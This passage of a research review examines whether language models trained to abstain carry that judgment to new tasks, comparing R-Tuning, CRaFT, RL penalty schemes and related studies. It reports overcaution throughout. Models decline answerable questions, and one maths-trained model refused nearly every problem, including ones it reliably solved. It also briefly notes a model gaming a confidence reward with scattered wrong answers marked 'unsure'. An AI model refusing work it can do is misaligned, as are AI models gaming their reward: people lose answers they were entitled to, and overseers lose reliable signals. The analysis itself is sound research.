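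The reset used no labels from the new task, but it did use the share of problems that were unanswerable. That share was a quarter, so the model declined the quarter of problems with the lowest scores. Someone using a model on real questions wouldn't know that share. It's also unclear how much of the ranking came from the training. The frozen model, prompted to choose between the two answers and "cannot answer" and given the same reset, scored 78% on HellaSwag and 82% on αNLI without that training, so much of what appeared to transfer may already have been in the model.

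More varied training data improved the cut-off. When half the training examples came from αNLI and half from MuSiQue, with the total number unchanged, false abstention on HellaSwag fell from 27% to 10%. Resetting the cut-off brought no further gain.

The results were much worse with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The network trained on MuSiQue declined 91% of the answerable αNLI problems and 70% of the answerable HellaSwag ones. The one trained on αNLI had the opposite problem, declining only 8% of the unanswerable HellaSwag problems. These figures may reflect poor ranking as well as a bad cut-off. At this size, a separate classifier trained on αNLI had an AUROC of only 0.63 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.96 for the larger model.

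Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should read abstention from a model's activations instead of training it in. They tested both approaches on four datasets of questions about documents. The larger model's fine-tuned judgment fell from 91% accuracy on its own dataset to 69% on the others, while a judgment read from a fixed direction in the activations fell only from 83% to 80%. But they reset the cut-off on each new dataset only for the fixed direction. Some of the gap could therefore come from the same threshold problem, and the comparison doesn't show that the fine-tuned judgment ranked the questions worse.

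### Caution without judgment

A prompt can make a model more cautious without making it more selective. Moon told models to abstain if their probability of being right was below a stated threshold, then added a line telling them to reply only with their answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, one model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of questions, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one.

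Besides misjudging their own knowledge, the models had trouble deciding when to abstain. In another test, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models only had to compare that probability with a threshold, but the threshold barely affected their choices. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

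These were small models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon reports that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' tests did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had declined every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that calibrated confidence was a better predictor of when models would abstain than their raw probabilities were.

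Reinforcement learning can produce caution without judgment too. Bottman and Oblomkov (*Honesty Is a Race*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the school maths problems in GSM8K, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, 70.1% of the answers the model gave were right. At that success rate, always answering and always abstaining earn the same average reward when λ is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model with penalties above and below this break-even value and tested it on 500 new problems.

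| Penalty λ | Multiple of break-even | Chance of being right needed to answer | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | ¼ | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Declining everything was better than answering everything, which would have lost about 2.1 points per problem on average. Answering only the problems it could reliably solve would have been better still, but the model didn't learn to do this.

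A likely reason is that training on one problem changes how the model responds to others. In a related logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov measured how much an update on one item changed the model's verdicts on the others. Before training, each update moved all the verdicts by almost the same amount, as if it were adjusting a single shared bias. If abstention on maths works the same way, training on the many problems where answering loses points can make the model also decline problems where answering wouldn't lose points.

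The run at 1.25 times break-even was more selective. The model declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and 1% of the rest. Its accuracy on the problems it answered rose above the required 75% within 40 training steps, so answering became worthwhile before the model had learned to give up.

This experiment trained and tested one small model on school maths, with only one or two runs per penalty, so it doesn't show how caution learned on trivia affects maths. It does suggest that a penalty can be mild on one task and severe on another. For a model that gets 40% of trivia questions right, the break-even penalty is 0.67, so the ordinary three-way reward's penalty of 1 is 1.5 times break-even. The same penalty would be well below break-even for the maths problems. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that fixed rewards often led models to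 abstain on every trivia question.

A model may retain its judgment internally even when it no longer acts on it. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task asks whether a conclusion follows from given rules, and the rewards they used drove some models to call nearly everything derivable. They took a simple classifier fitted to the original model's activations and applied it unchanged to ten of these collapsed models. It still ranked derivable conclusions above underivable ones with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99, but at its original cut-off it called 55–98% of the underivable ones derivable, much as the models themselves now did. These models had learned to overclaim rather than to abstain, but as with the over-cautious model in the maths example, the ranking is intact and the cut-off is in the wrong place.

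## The claim that refusal is a general skill

In their 2023 paper on R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues describe refusal (meaning abstention) as a "meta-skill" that models can learn on some tasks and use on others. They tested this idea on short factual questions and classification. A year earlier, researchers at Anthropic had tried a wider range of tasks, but their models estimated their own chance of success instead of abstaining.

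### Predicting success beyond trivia

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. They had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they included the question in the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", in effect setting a target of two thirds. They added a small output layer to predict this probability and fine-tuned the whole model with it.

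They then tested a 52-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, school maths problems (GSM8K), Python programming and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. For comparison, they trained a second version on all of these tasks except GSM8K. The table gives each version's AUROC, which measures ranking, and its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

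| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, wider training | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Ranking transferred very well to arithmetic, perhaps because hard sums usually look hard. It transferred much less well to the other three tasks but was still better than random. Larger models generally ranked better on new tasks.

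The probabilities themselves transferred badly. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model's estimates were almost always low, and its Brier score was far worse than a constant estimate of 50% would have received. A system that abstained below 50% would probably have declined most of the test, including many passages it could complete. Kadavath and colleagues found that the trivia-trained models were mostly underconfident on new tasks, even though nothing in the training rewarded caution. Wider training didn't reliably fix the probabilities. On GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, the more widely trained version ranked problems better but was overconfident.

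Some of the transfer was sensible. The model estimated an 18% chance that it would correctly answer which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had used only questions without added text. Showing the model more of a worked solution to a maths problem also tended to raise its estimate.

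A predictor like this could measure how hard a question is for models in general rather than what this model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pre-training data, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right. The first model gave an average estimate of 46.3% on the questions that only it could answer and 40.8% on those that only the other could. The second gave 47.7% and 40.9%. Each model's estimates partly reflected its own knowledge, but the gaps are only 5.5 and 6.8 points. If the rest is a sense of which trivia questions are hard, there is little reason to expect it to help with code. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that generalization was only partial.

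### R-Tuning on held-out topics

Zhang and colleagues trained three open models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Their first experiment used ParaRel, a collection of questions such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. They trained on 5,575 questions from 15 of its 31 domains and used 13,974 from the other 16 as the out-of-domain test. They split MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the same way, into 2,448 training questions and 9,155 out-of-domain ones.

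In a third experiment, they trained on five datasets together: ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA, WiCE and FEVER. HotpotQA questions require combining several supplied documents, and the task in WiCE and FEVER is to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. They tested out-of-domain performance on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a collection built to study invented answers.

The table gives average precision in percent, with R-Tuning first and ordinary fine-tuning second.

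| Model | ParaRel, held-out topics | MMLU, held-out subjects | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 69.41 / 68.42 | 24.75 / 26.08 | 73.85 / 72.11 |
| LLaMA-7B | 74.61 / 78.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.17 / 76.22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.30 / 64.12 | 77.41 / 67.38 | 80.36 / 75.73 |

R-Tuning is ahead in seven of the nine comparisons. Its loss with the smallest model on MMLU means little because that model performed at about chance level. Its other loss, by 3.5 points to ordinary fine-tuning with LLaMA-7B on held-out ParaRel topics, is harder to dismiss. With LLaMA-13B on the same topics, R-Tuning won by 13.2 points. Most of the difference between the two results came from ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 14 points lower with the larger model, while R-Tuning scored less than three points higher. Zhang and colleagues attribute ordinary fine-tuning's drop to badly calibrated confidence.

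The two methods also rank answers by different scores. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the probability of the answer, while R-Tuning combines that with the probability of saying "sure". A fairer test might give the ordinary model a better measure of confidence too, which Zhang and colleagues did by sampling ten answers and using the share that agreed. A variant of R-Tuning that labels training questions by how much the model's answers vary still scored 2.5 to 11.8 points higher in all six held-out comparisons. This is reasonable evidence that ranking carries over to new topics. But with LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, the ordinary model's plain answer probability scored higher than both.

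Calibration transferred less well, as in the Anthropic experiment. The variant's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02–0.06 on the ParaRel topics it had trained on and 0.05–0.13 on the held-out topics. The sampling method's gaps on the held-out topics were larger, at 0.26–0.29.

HaluEval is a weaker test of generality than it looks because it resembles part of the training data. According to *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a suite of safety tests, HaluEval takes its question-answering material from HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets. Both supply a passage with each question. One HaluEval item asks whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam titles and includes background on Stark, so the model is partly judging whether the passage contains the answer. R-Tuning gained 10 to 16 points on HotpotQA but only 1 to 5 on HaluEval. Across all six tests and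 three model sizes, ordinary fine-tuning beat R-Tuning in 6 of 18 comparisons, including MMLU at every size.

Zhang and colleagues also say that training on several tasks strengthens the skill. They didn't vary the number of training tasks while keeping the test the same, so their results can't show this.

### Refusal rates and lost answers

The paper reports results on three sets of unanswerable questions: FalseQA, whose questions have false premises; NEC, which asks about invented things; and SelfAware, whose questions have no definite answer. R-Tuning declined 87–99% of them, depending on the set and the model. Ordinary fine-tuned models declined 1–35% and the original models 2–28%, although their prompts said they could decline. The answer-replaced version of R-Tuning declined at least 97% in every case.

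These tests contained no answerable questions, so they can't show whether a model declines indiscriminately. SelfAware includes 2,337 answerable questions, but Zhang and colleagues used only the 1,032 unanswerable ones. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) evaluates other training methods on versions of FalseQA and NEC that include equal numbers of answerable questions. The method that declined most often also declined the most unanswerable questions, but it had the lowest abstention precision.

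In the R-Tuning paper, Zhang and colleagues also report how many questions the answer-replaced version answered, and how accurate the original model was on those questions and on the whole test. These figures give the share of the original model's right answers that the answer-replaced version declined to give. The last column shows what that share would be if the answer-replaced version had declined the same number of questions at random.

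| Test | Model | Questions answered | Original right answers declined | If declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained topics | 7B | 44% | 16% | 56% |
| ParaRel, held-out topics | 7B | 28% | 49% | 72% |
| ParaRel, trained topics | 13B | 44% | 17% | 56% |
| ParaRel, held-out topics | 13B | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 7B | 10% | 85% | 90% |
| MMLU, held-out subjects | 7B | 13% | 82% | 87% |
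| MMLU, trained subjects | 13B | 43% | 43% | 57% |
| MMLU, held-out subjects | 13B | 48% | 37% | 52% |

Some of the ability to choose which questions to decline transferred to new ParaRel topics, but both models chose less well there and declined more often. LLaMA-7B lost about half of the original model's right answers, three times the share it lost on the topics it had trained on. Its choices were still better than random, and 70% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 43% for an ordinary fine-tuned model that answered everything.

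On MMLU, LLaMA-7B was barely selective, even on subjects it had trained on. The original model got only 27–31% of these four-option questions right, so many of the correct answers lost through refusal training were probably lucky guesses. LLaMA-13B was moderately selective, about equally on new subjects and those it had trained on.

### From these results to a meta-skill

Zhang and colleagues call the ability to refuse "task-agnostic", which is a much stronger claim than saying it carries over to new topics. Their training and test sets consist of short factual questions, multiple-choice questions and judgments about whether evidence supports a claim. MMLU includes mathematics, but the model only has to pick a letter, and the scoring method leaves no room for working out the answer. They tested no open-ended mathematics, writing or code. Kadavath and colleagues did test mathematics and code,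 and their results vary so much between tasks that success on one is weak evidence of success on another.

The refusal rates don't by themselves show that a model has a single ability to notice missing knowledge, because general caution or a narrower ability to spot unfamiliar words would produce the same rates. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a reason to take the narrower explanation seriously. It separates false answers that draw on what a model has learned about the subject from those that don't. A Llama model was trained to decline 1,000 questions that led to the second type of false answer, alongside 1,000 questions it answered correctly. It then declined 82% of new questions of the second type. Training on the first type generalized poorly. A model might therefore learn to decline questions about an invented animal but still give false answers about a real person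 it has learned something about.

An imperfect general skill could produce this uneven improvement, but so could several narrower skills that overlap on similar questions. A defender of the general-skill claim could also argue that small models trained on a few thousand questions are a harsh test. Researchers have not reached a consensus on the broader claim. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), reviewing earlier work, says that instruction-tuned abstention struggles to generalize across domains and models.

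### Later tests

More recent studies make similar claims with different training methods. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to match a model's stated confidence to how consistently it answers. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives models a description in words of how well they know each answer. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends abstention training to questions about images and reports a "domain-agnostic honesty". *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a policy that "transfers beyond trained domains", a claim based partly on a set of questions about obscure facts.

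The table compares what the main studies trained on with what they treated as new.

| Study | Trained on | Tested as out-of-domain | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | TriviaQA | Arithmetic, LAMBADA, GSM8K, Python | Type of task |
| Zhang and colleagues, one dataset | Some topics in ParaRel or MMLU | The remaining topics | Subject |
| Zhang and colleagues, five datasets | ParaRel, MMLU, WiCE, HotpotQA, FEVER | HaluEval questions | Collection, with material shared with HotpotQA |
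| An and Xu | ParaRel | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SciQ | Subject and style of question |
| Dong and colleagues | TriviaQA, SciQ, Natural Questions | WebQuestions | Source of the questions |
| Song and colleagues | InfoSeek, factual questions about images | VizWiz and PMC-VQA, plus ScienceQA as a "cross-dataset" test | Subject and image quality |

Only Kadavath and colleagues moved to open-ended mathematics or code, and their models weren't learning to abstain.

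An and Xu have the model answer each question ten times during training, then group answers that mean the same thing. The model earns a reward for saying "sure" after an answer that belongs to a group of at least five, or "unsure" after one that doesn't. They treat "unsure" as abstention. They also had to reward correct answers, because otherwise the model produced scattered wrong answers and still earned the first reward by labeling them "unsure".

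They also retested the answer-replaced version of R-Tuning, again training it on ParaRel. The table shows the percentage of all questions that Llama3-8B-Instruct answered correctly.

| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, always answers | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| No training, prompt with examples of "I don't know" | 31.7 | 55.3 | 18.1 | 56.4 |
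| R-Tuning, answer replaced | 40.5 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| Semantic-confidence reward | 59.4 | 61.7 | 21.7 | 52.4 |

The original model answered a larger share of TriviaQA and SciQ correctly than of ParaRel, so a model that abstains well should have answered more of those questions. But R-Tuning's score was 83% of the original model's on ParaRel and only 38% on TriviaQA and 22% on SciQ. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, and its SciQ score fell from 68.8% to 19.9%. An and Xu don't say how much of the drop came from declining to answer and how much from new errors, but they found that needless abstention increased on the new datasets for a closely related supervised method.

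An and Xu also compute a combined score that rewards keeping right answers and declining the rest. On this score, the original models beat R-Tuning in four of six out-of-domain comparisons when both had the same prompt with examples of "I don't know". In those four, the training did more harm than good. On ParaRel, the training distribution, R-Tuning beat their method with both models, so testing only there would have favoured the method that transferred worse.

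The semantic-confidence reward did much better, with the highest combined score on all three new datasets for both models. It still caused false abstention, reducing Llama's correct answers on Natural Questions by two fifths. An and Xu suggest that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised tuning. Trained on the same data, Llama answered 47.3% of TriviaQA correctly after reinforcement learning and 24.0% after supervised tuning. However, the reinforcement-learning version gave an answer before stating its confidence, while the supervised version could only answer or decline, so the format may explain part of the difference.

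The evidence from *FAITH* is much weaker. The paper counts both right answers to known questions and refusals of unknown ones as truthful, and does not report them separately. With its method, Llama3-8B scored 34.0% on WebQuestions, against 33.4% for the best competing method, a difference of about eight questions out of 1,348. It scored 33.8% without the step that looks up passages in Wikipedia. The supervised stage always uses the reference answer as its target, even for unknown questions, so the gain may reflect better answering more than better abstention. WebQuestions also resembles Natural Questions, which was in the training data, since both draw on what people ask on the web.

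Song and colleagues offer better evidence of selective transfer. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images, on 20,000 questions about pictures that require encyclopaedic knowledge. They counted a question as known if at least seven of the model's ten sampled answers were right. The method that worked best on a new subject was training on ranked pairs of replies, much as Cheng and colleagues did with text.

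The 7-billion-parameter model was tested on science questions from ScienceQA, half known and half unknown. Compared with prompting alone, the paired training raised the share of unknown questions that the model declined from 52% to 71% and reduced the number of right answers by only 7%. Ordinary supervised abstention training raised warranted declines almost as much but reduced right answers by 21%. The overall gain from the paired training was 7.7 points, close to its 8.6-point gain on the original image questions. A general increase in caution would be unlikely to produce this result. However, the test still shows transfer only from one set of factual questions to another, in a single model whose prompt included an example of declining.

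The paper's other tests can't show whether a model recognizes which questions it should refuse or just refuses more often. Song and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions from VizWiz, which contains blurred or obscured photographs. Supervised training raised the refusal rate on these questions from 84.3% to 95.6%. The PMC-VQA questions, about medical images, do have answers, but Song and colleagues counted every refusal as truthful because the original model lacks medical expertise. Their best model refused 93.9% of these questions. They don't report how many of them it would have answered correctly, so some of the refusals that raised its score may have been false abstentions.

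## New subjects, supplied documents and changed prompts

In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether trained abstention still works on a different dataset. They used the answer-replaced form of refusal-aware tuning, then tested with a different dataset or model. The datasets were MMLU, HellaSwag, Knowledge Crosswords (which requires combining several facts) and a set of questions about which propaganda technique a news article uses. Abstain accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly or rightly declines, fell by as much as 33.8%.

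Either poor ranking or a bad threshold could cause such a drop. For example, a model that learned to decline everything on a hard dataset would score badly on an easy one. Feng and colleagues saw tuning produce this habit on Knowledge Crosswords, where most training questions called for abstention and the tuned model declined everything. Their transfer test shows that abstention carried over badly in models of that time, but it doesn't show whether the cause was poor ranking or a threshold that made the models decline too often.

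### From one trivia set to another

Counting right and wrong answers separately makes it easier to tell these two failures apart. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports both counts for models trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions. Its method, CRaFT, is a form of refusal-aware tuning that selects training questions more carefully.

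CRaFT addresses two faults in the usual labels. Questions that look nearly identical in the model's activations can get opposite labels, which makes it hard for the model to learn which questions it can answer. Labels can also go out of date, because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on MMLU questions it already knew well, its chance of choosing the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that chance had been below one half. CRaFT begins with a similar trial run and discards the unknown questions on which the model improves. From the rest, it keeps the known questions that the model answers most consistently and the unknown ones that it answers least consistently.

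The table shows results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. "Right" is the share of all questions answered correctly, and "reliability" is the share of the given answers that were correct.

| Method | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, reliability | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, always answers | 66.8% | 67% | 40.3% | 40% |
| No training, prompted to abstain | 53.9% | 72% | 31.1% | 45% |
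| Fine-tuned without "I don't know" | 55.0% | 59% | 21.0% | 30% |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 45.4% | 77% | 17.2% | 40% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 80% | 19.0% | 41% |

On TriviaQA, CRaFT made the model's answers much more reliable. On Natural Questions, the trained model declined 54% of the questions, yet its answers were hardly more reliable than when the original model answered everything. The original model could have achieved about the same reliability by declining questions at random. Prompting the original model to abstain gave more right answers and better reliability than CRaFT did.

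The version in the third row, however, was trained without any "I don't know" targets, and its right answers on Natural Questions still fell by almost half. Some of the loss under CRaFT is therefore probably lost ability rather than abstention. CRaFT's answers were more reliable than this version's, so some judgment may have carried over, but damage from fine-tuning may have cancelled the benefit.

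The older LLaMA2-7B-Chat did better. Before CRaFT training, it answered 29.3% of Natural Questions correctly. After training, 41% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 35% when Zhu and colleagues only prompted it to abstain. Some judgment about when to abstain carried over, but the model answered only 15.8% of all the questions correctly, a little over half as many as before training.

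Zhu and colleagues propose a Truthful Helpfulness Score, which combines right and wrong answers in one number. If the original model gets a share *R*₀ right and *W*₀ wrong, and the tuned model gets *R* right and *W* wrong, the score is *R* − *W* × *R*₀/*W*₀. This is the average reward under the break-even penalty described earlier, so the original model scores zero whether it answers every question, none or a random selection. On Natural Questions, CRaFT scored 0.4 points with LLaMA3, against 5.0 for prompting alone. With LLaMA2, it scored 6.5, against 4.8 for prompting alone.

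Multiple-choice questions gave a much better result. After training on MMLU, LLaMA3 scored 21.4 on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 5.6 for prompting alone. Its wrong answers fell from 19.5% to 12.7%, while its right answers fell only from 80.6% to 74.1%. The model's judgment about when to abstain carried over to ARC-Challenge, though it also became moderately more cautious. The change of subject was smaller here because MMLU also contains science questions. Zhu and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, whereas they had updated all of the model's parameters in the trivia experiment. In the multiple-choice experiment, fine-tuning without "I don't know" left accuracy on ARC-Challenge almost unchanged.

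False abstention doesn't always get worse on a new trivia set. Cheng and colleagues built their training questions from TriviaQA. In their figures, as cited by Zhu and colleagues, supervised tuning reduced accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a relative loss of a little over a third on each. But in Zhu and colleagues' own test of refusal-aware tuning, LLaMA3 lost 32% of its right answers on TriviaQA and 57% on Natural Questions.

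### Passages that don't contain the answer

When a question comes with a passage, a model may need to detect that the answer is missing from the passage rather than from its memory. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models on TimeQA, a set of questions about particular dates, each with a long document. One question is who the actress Anna Karina was married to from 1966 to 1967. She divorced in 1965 and remarried in 1968, so the right response is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named her later husband.

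They then tested the models on three datasets that don't depend on dates. SQuAD v2 asks questions about Wikipedia passages, many of which look answerable but aren't. They sampled 3,000 of its questions, of which 1,531 were unanswerable. For MMLU and HellaSwag, they made 12% of the questions unanswerable by deleting the correct option. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions each model declined, then the share of answerable questions it declined. Both kinds of training used the easier half of TimeQA.

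| Test | Model | No training | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% / 1.3% | 69.4% / 22.5% | not tested |
| SQuAD v2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.7% / 71.3% | 68.7% / 45.3% | 0.7% / 0.3% |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.1% / 3.4% | 17.4% / 5.2% | not tested |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.5% / 5.9% | 11.7% / 7.6% | 3.3% / 0.1% |
| HellaSwag | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9% / 2.5% | 13.8% / 7.6% | not tested |
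| HellaSwag | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.0% / 15.2% | 17.9% / 9.1% | 2.1% / 0.1% |

The gap between how often a model correctly abstains and how often it declines answerable questions shows how selective it is. On SQuAD, supervised tuning raised the larger model's correct abstentions from 193 to 1,062 and its declines of answerable questions from 19 to 330. The gap grew from 11 to 47 points, so the model became more selective, but it also became a good deal more cautious. Some of those 330 declines may have been harmless because the model would have answered incorrectly, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the questions it would have got right.

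The smaller model declined most SQuAD questions before tuning. Tuning reduced its correct abstentions from 1,266 to 1,052, although the paper describes the gains as consistent. Declines of answerable questions fell further, from 1,047 to 665, so the gap between the decline rates for unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 11 to 23 points. The model had become less cautious and more selective, although its correct abstentions alone would suggest that the training had failed.

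Abstention transferred much less to the multiple-choice tests. On HellaSwag, the larger model made 26 more correct abstentions but also declined 90 more answerable questions. SQuAD resembles the training task because in both the model must judge whether a passage supports an answer, while the multiple-choice tests require it to notice that every option is wrong. Training on the harder half of TimeQA helped the larger model about as much on SQuAD but barely changed its number of correct abstentions on the two multiple-choice tests.

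Reinforcement learning instead reduced caution. The small model declined only 15 of the 3,000 SQuAD questions. According to one passage, the Netherlands often uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol for pharmacy. When asked which country no longer uses it, the model answered "Netherlands".

The tendency to decline did not carry over to the three tests, where the model declined only 30 questions in total. It's unclear whether the ability to judge which questions to decline carried over. Of the 30 declines, 24 were correct, which could mean that the model could still tell which questions were unanswerable but had far too high a threshold for declining. The evidence for this is weak, however, because a version trained on the harder questions got only 3 of its 19 declines right on MMLU and HellaSwag.

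The mix of training questions probably explains some of the overconfidence. Besides a small bonus for formatting, a correct abstention earned 1 point, a fully correct answer earned 2, and a wrong answer or mistaken abstention earned nothing. Only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, so always abstaining would earn an average of 0.124 points per question. Always answering would earn more if the model got more than about 7% of the answerable questions right. Changing the mix had much the same effect as changing the penalty for a wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues made half the questions unanswerable, the break-even point rose to 50%, and the model learned to decline every question in the TimeQA test.

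### Retrieved documents, useful and useless

Systems that search for information often put several documents in the prompt, some of them irrelevant. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how irrelevant documents affect abstention. They gave Qwen2.5-7B short factual questions in Chinese with no documents, with ten irrelevant ones, or with one useful document and nine irrelevant ones. They chose irrelevant documents that resembled useful ones, which made the test harder.

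The study compared ordinary refusal-aware tuning, which used no documents, with several kinds of training that put documents in the prompt. The table shows how often each version declined questions that the original model could usually answer from memory.

| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One useful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
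| Irrelevant documents, with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |
| Useful and irrelevant documents, always with an answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The two kinds of document training combined | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Irrelevant documents made even the untrained model decline questions it knew, and refusal-aware tuning nearly doubled the rate. The paper's other figures imply that, with irrelevant documents, the tuned model declined about 76% of unknown questions and 68% of known ones. With no documents, it declined 28% of unknown questions and 11% of known ones. The irrelevant documents therefore made the tuned model decline much more often and distinguish less well between unknown and known questions.

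Even so, with irrelevant documents, refusal-aware tuning raised the share of responses that were either correct answers or warranted refusals from 29.0% to 45.7%. The share rose because the untrained model had often given wrong answers.

Training with irrelevant documents worked better, but the model's judgment about when to decline carried over only to prompts full of irrelevant text, not to prompts that supplied the answer. When all ten documents were irrelevant, the model declined about 58% of unknown questions and 27% of known ones, and its overall score was 62.0%. When one of the documents contained the answer, it still declined 17.1% of known questions, and its overall score was 78.7%, against 86.3% for the untrained model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model relying on its own knowledge and ignoring the useful document.

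Adding training examples with useful documents removed nearly all the false abstention, but also most abstention overall. With ten irrelevant documents, the model trained on the combined data declined only 6% of all questions, with an overall score of 46.0%. These results show that abstention learned without documents can fail badly when a search returns nothing useful. They come from one model and one set of short questions, so they don't establish the best mix of training documents.

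### Learning cue words instead of looking

A model can also appear to judge the evidence while relying on the wording of the question. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied questions that people might ask a household robot. The robot has to decide whether images from a home support an answer. If it hasn't been in the bathroom, for example, it can't know whether the bathroom floor is wet. Annotators wrote 1,636 questions that called for abstention, and Wu and colleagues combined them with 1,636 answerable questions from an existing collection.

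Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on this material raised its share of correct decisions about whether to answer from 59.6% to 86.5%. The tuned model gained almost nothing from the real images, since it still scored 85.9% when random images replaced them. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words in the question also scored 85.9%.

Some abstentions are still more than guesses, because the wording alone can show that a question can't be answered. For example, whether a painting is beautiful is a matter of taste, and a robot that can only look can't tell what is inside a closed box. For other questions, the answer depends on what is in the scene. A question about the material of the teddy bear on the bed is answerable only if there is a teddy bear there, and a question about "the white cabinet" is unclear only if there are several white cabinets.

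Wu and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of five kinds of question, and two of the five depend on the scene in this way. A classifier that caught only the other three kinds would find about 60% of the questions that call for abstention. The word-frequency classifier found 85%, so it probably also picked up differences in style between the newly written questions and the existing ones.

When Wu and colleagues asked the tuned models the same question about different scenes, the models gave identical responses even where the right response differed. So the high score doesn't show that they learned to judge visual evidence. The same problem could affect any text benchmark whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different writers. An easy check would be to test whether a word-frequency classifier can tell the two kinds of question apart.

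### When the prompt no longer mentions abstention

Some models trained to abstain still need an instruction in the prompt to do so. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with a small reward for declining to answer. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

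This is the starkest failure of transfer among these studies, because only a line in the prompt changed and the model's caution did not transfer at all. It is unclear whether its judgment transferred, because Wang and colleagues don't report a confidence score. They describe the result in a short passage that names neither the model nor the test set.

Surprisingly, training on the prompts without the instruction didn't teach the model to abstain unprompted. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces, and the model may never have said "I don't know" without being told that it could. The result may not apply to refusal-aware tuning, because its training data includes abstentions.

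The prompts that Zhou and colleagues list for their Qwen models on temporal questions all tell the model to give "No Answer" if there is no correct answer. The gains from supervised tuning might be smaller without that instruction. The small model also declined more of both the unanswerable and the answerable questions when the only example in the prompt was an unanswerable question.

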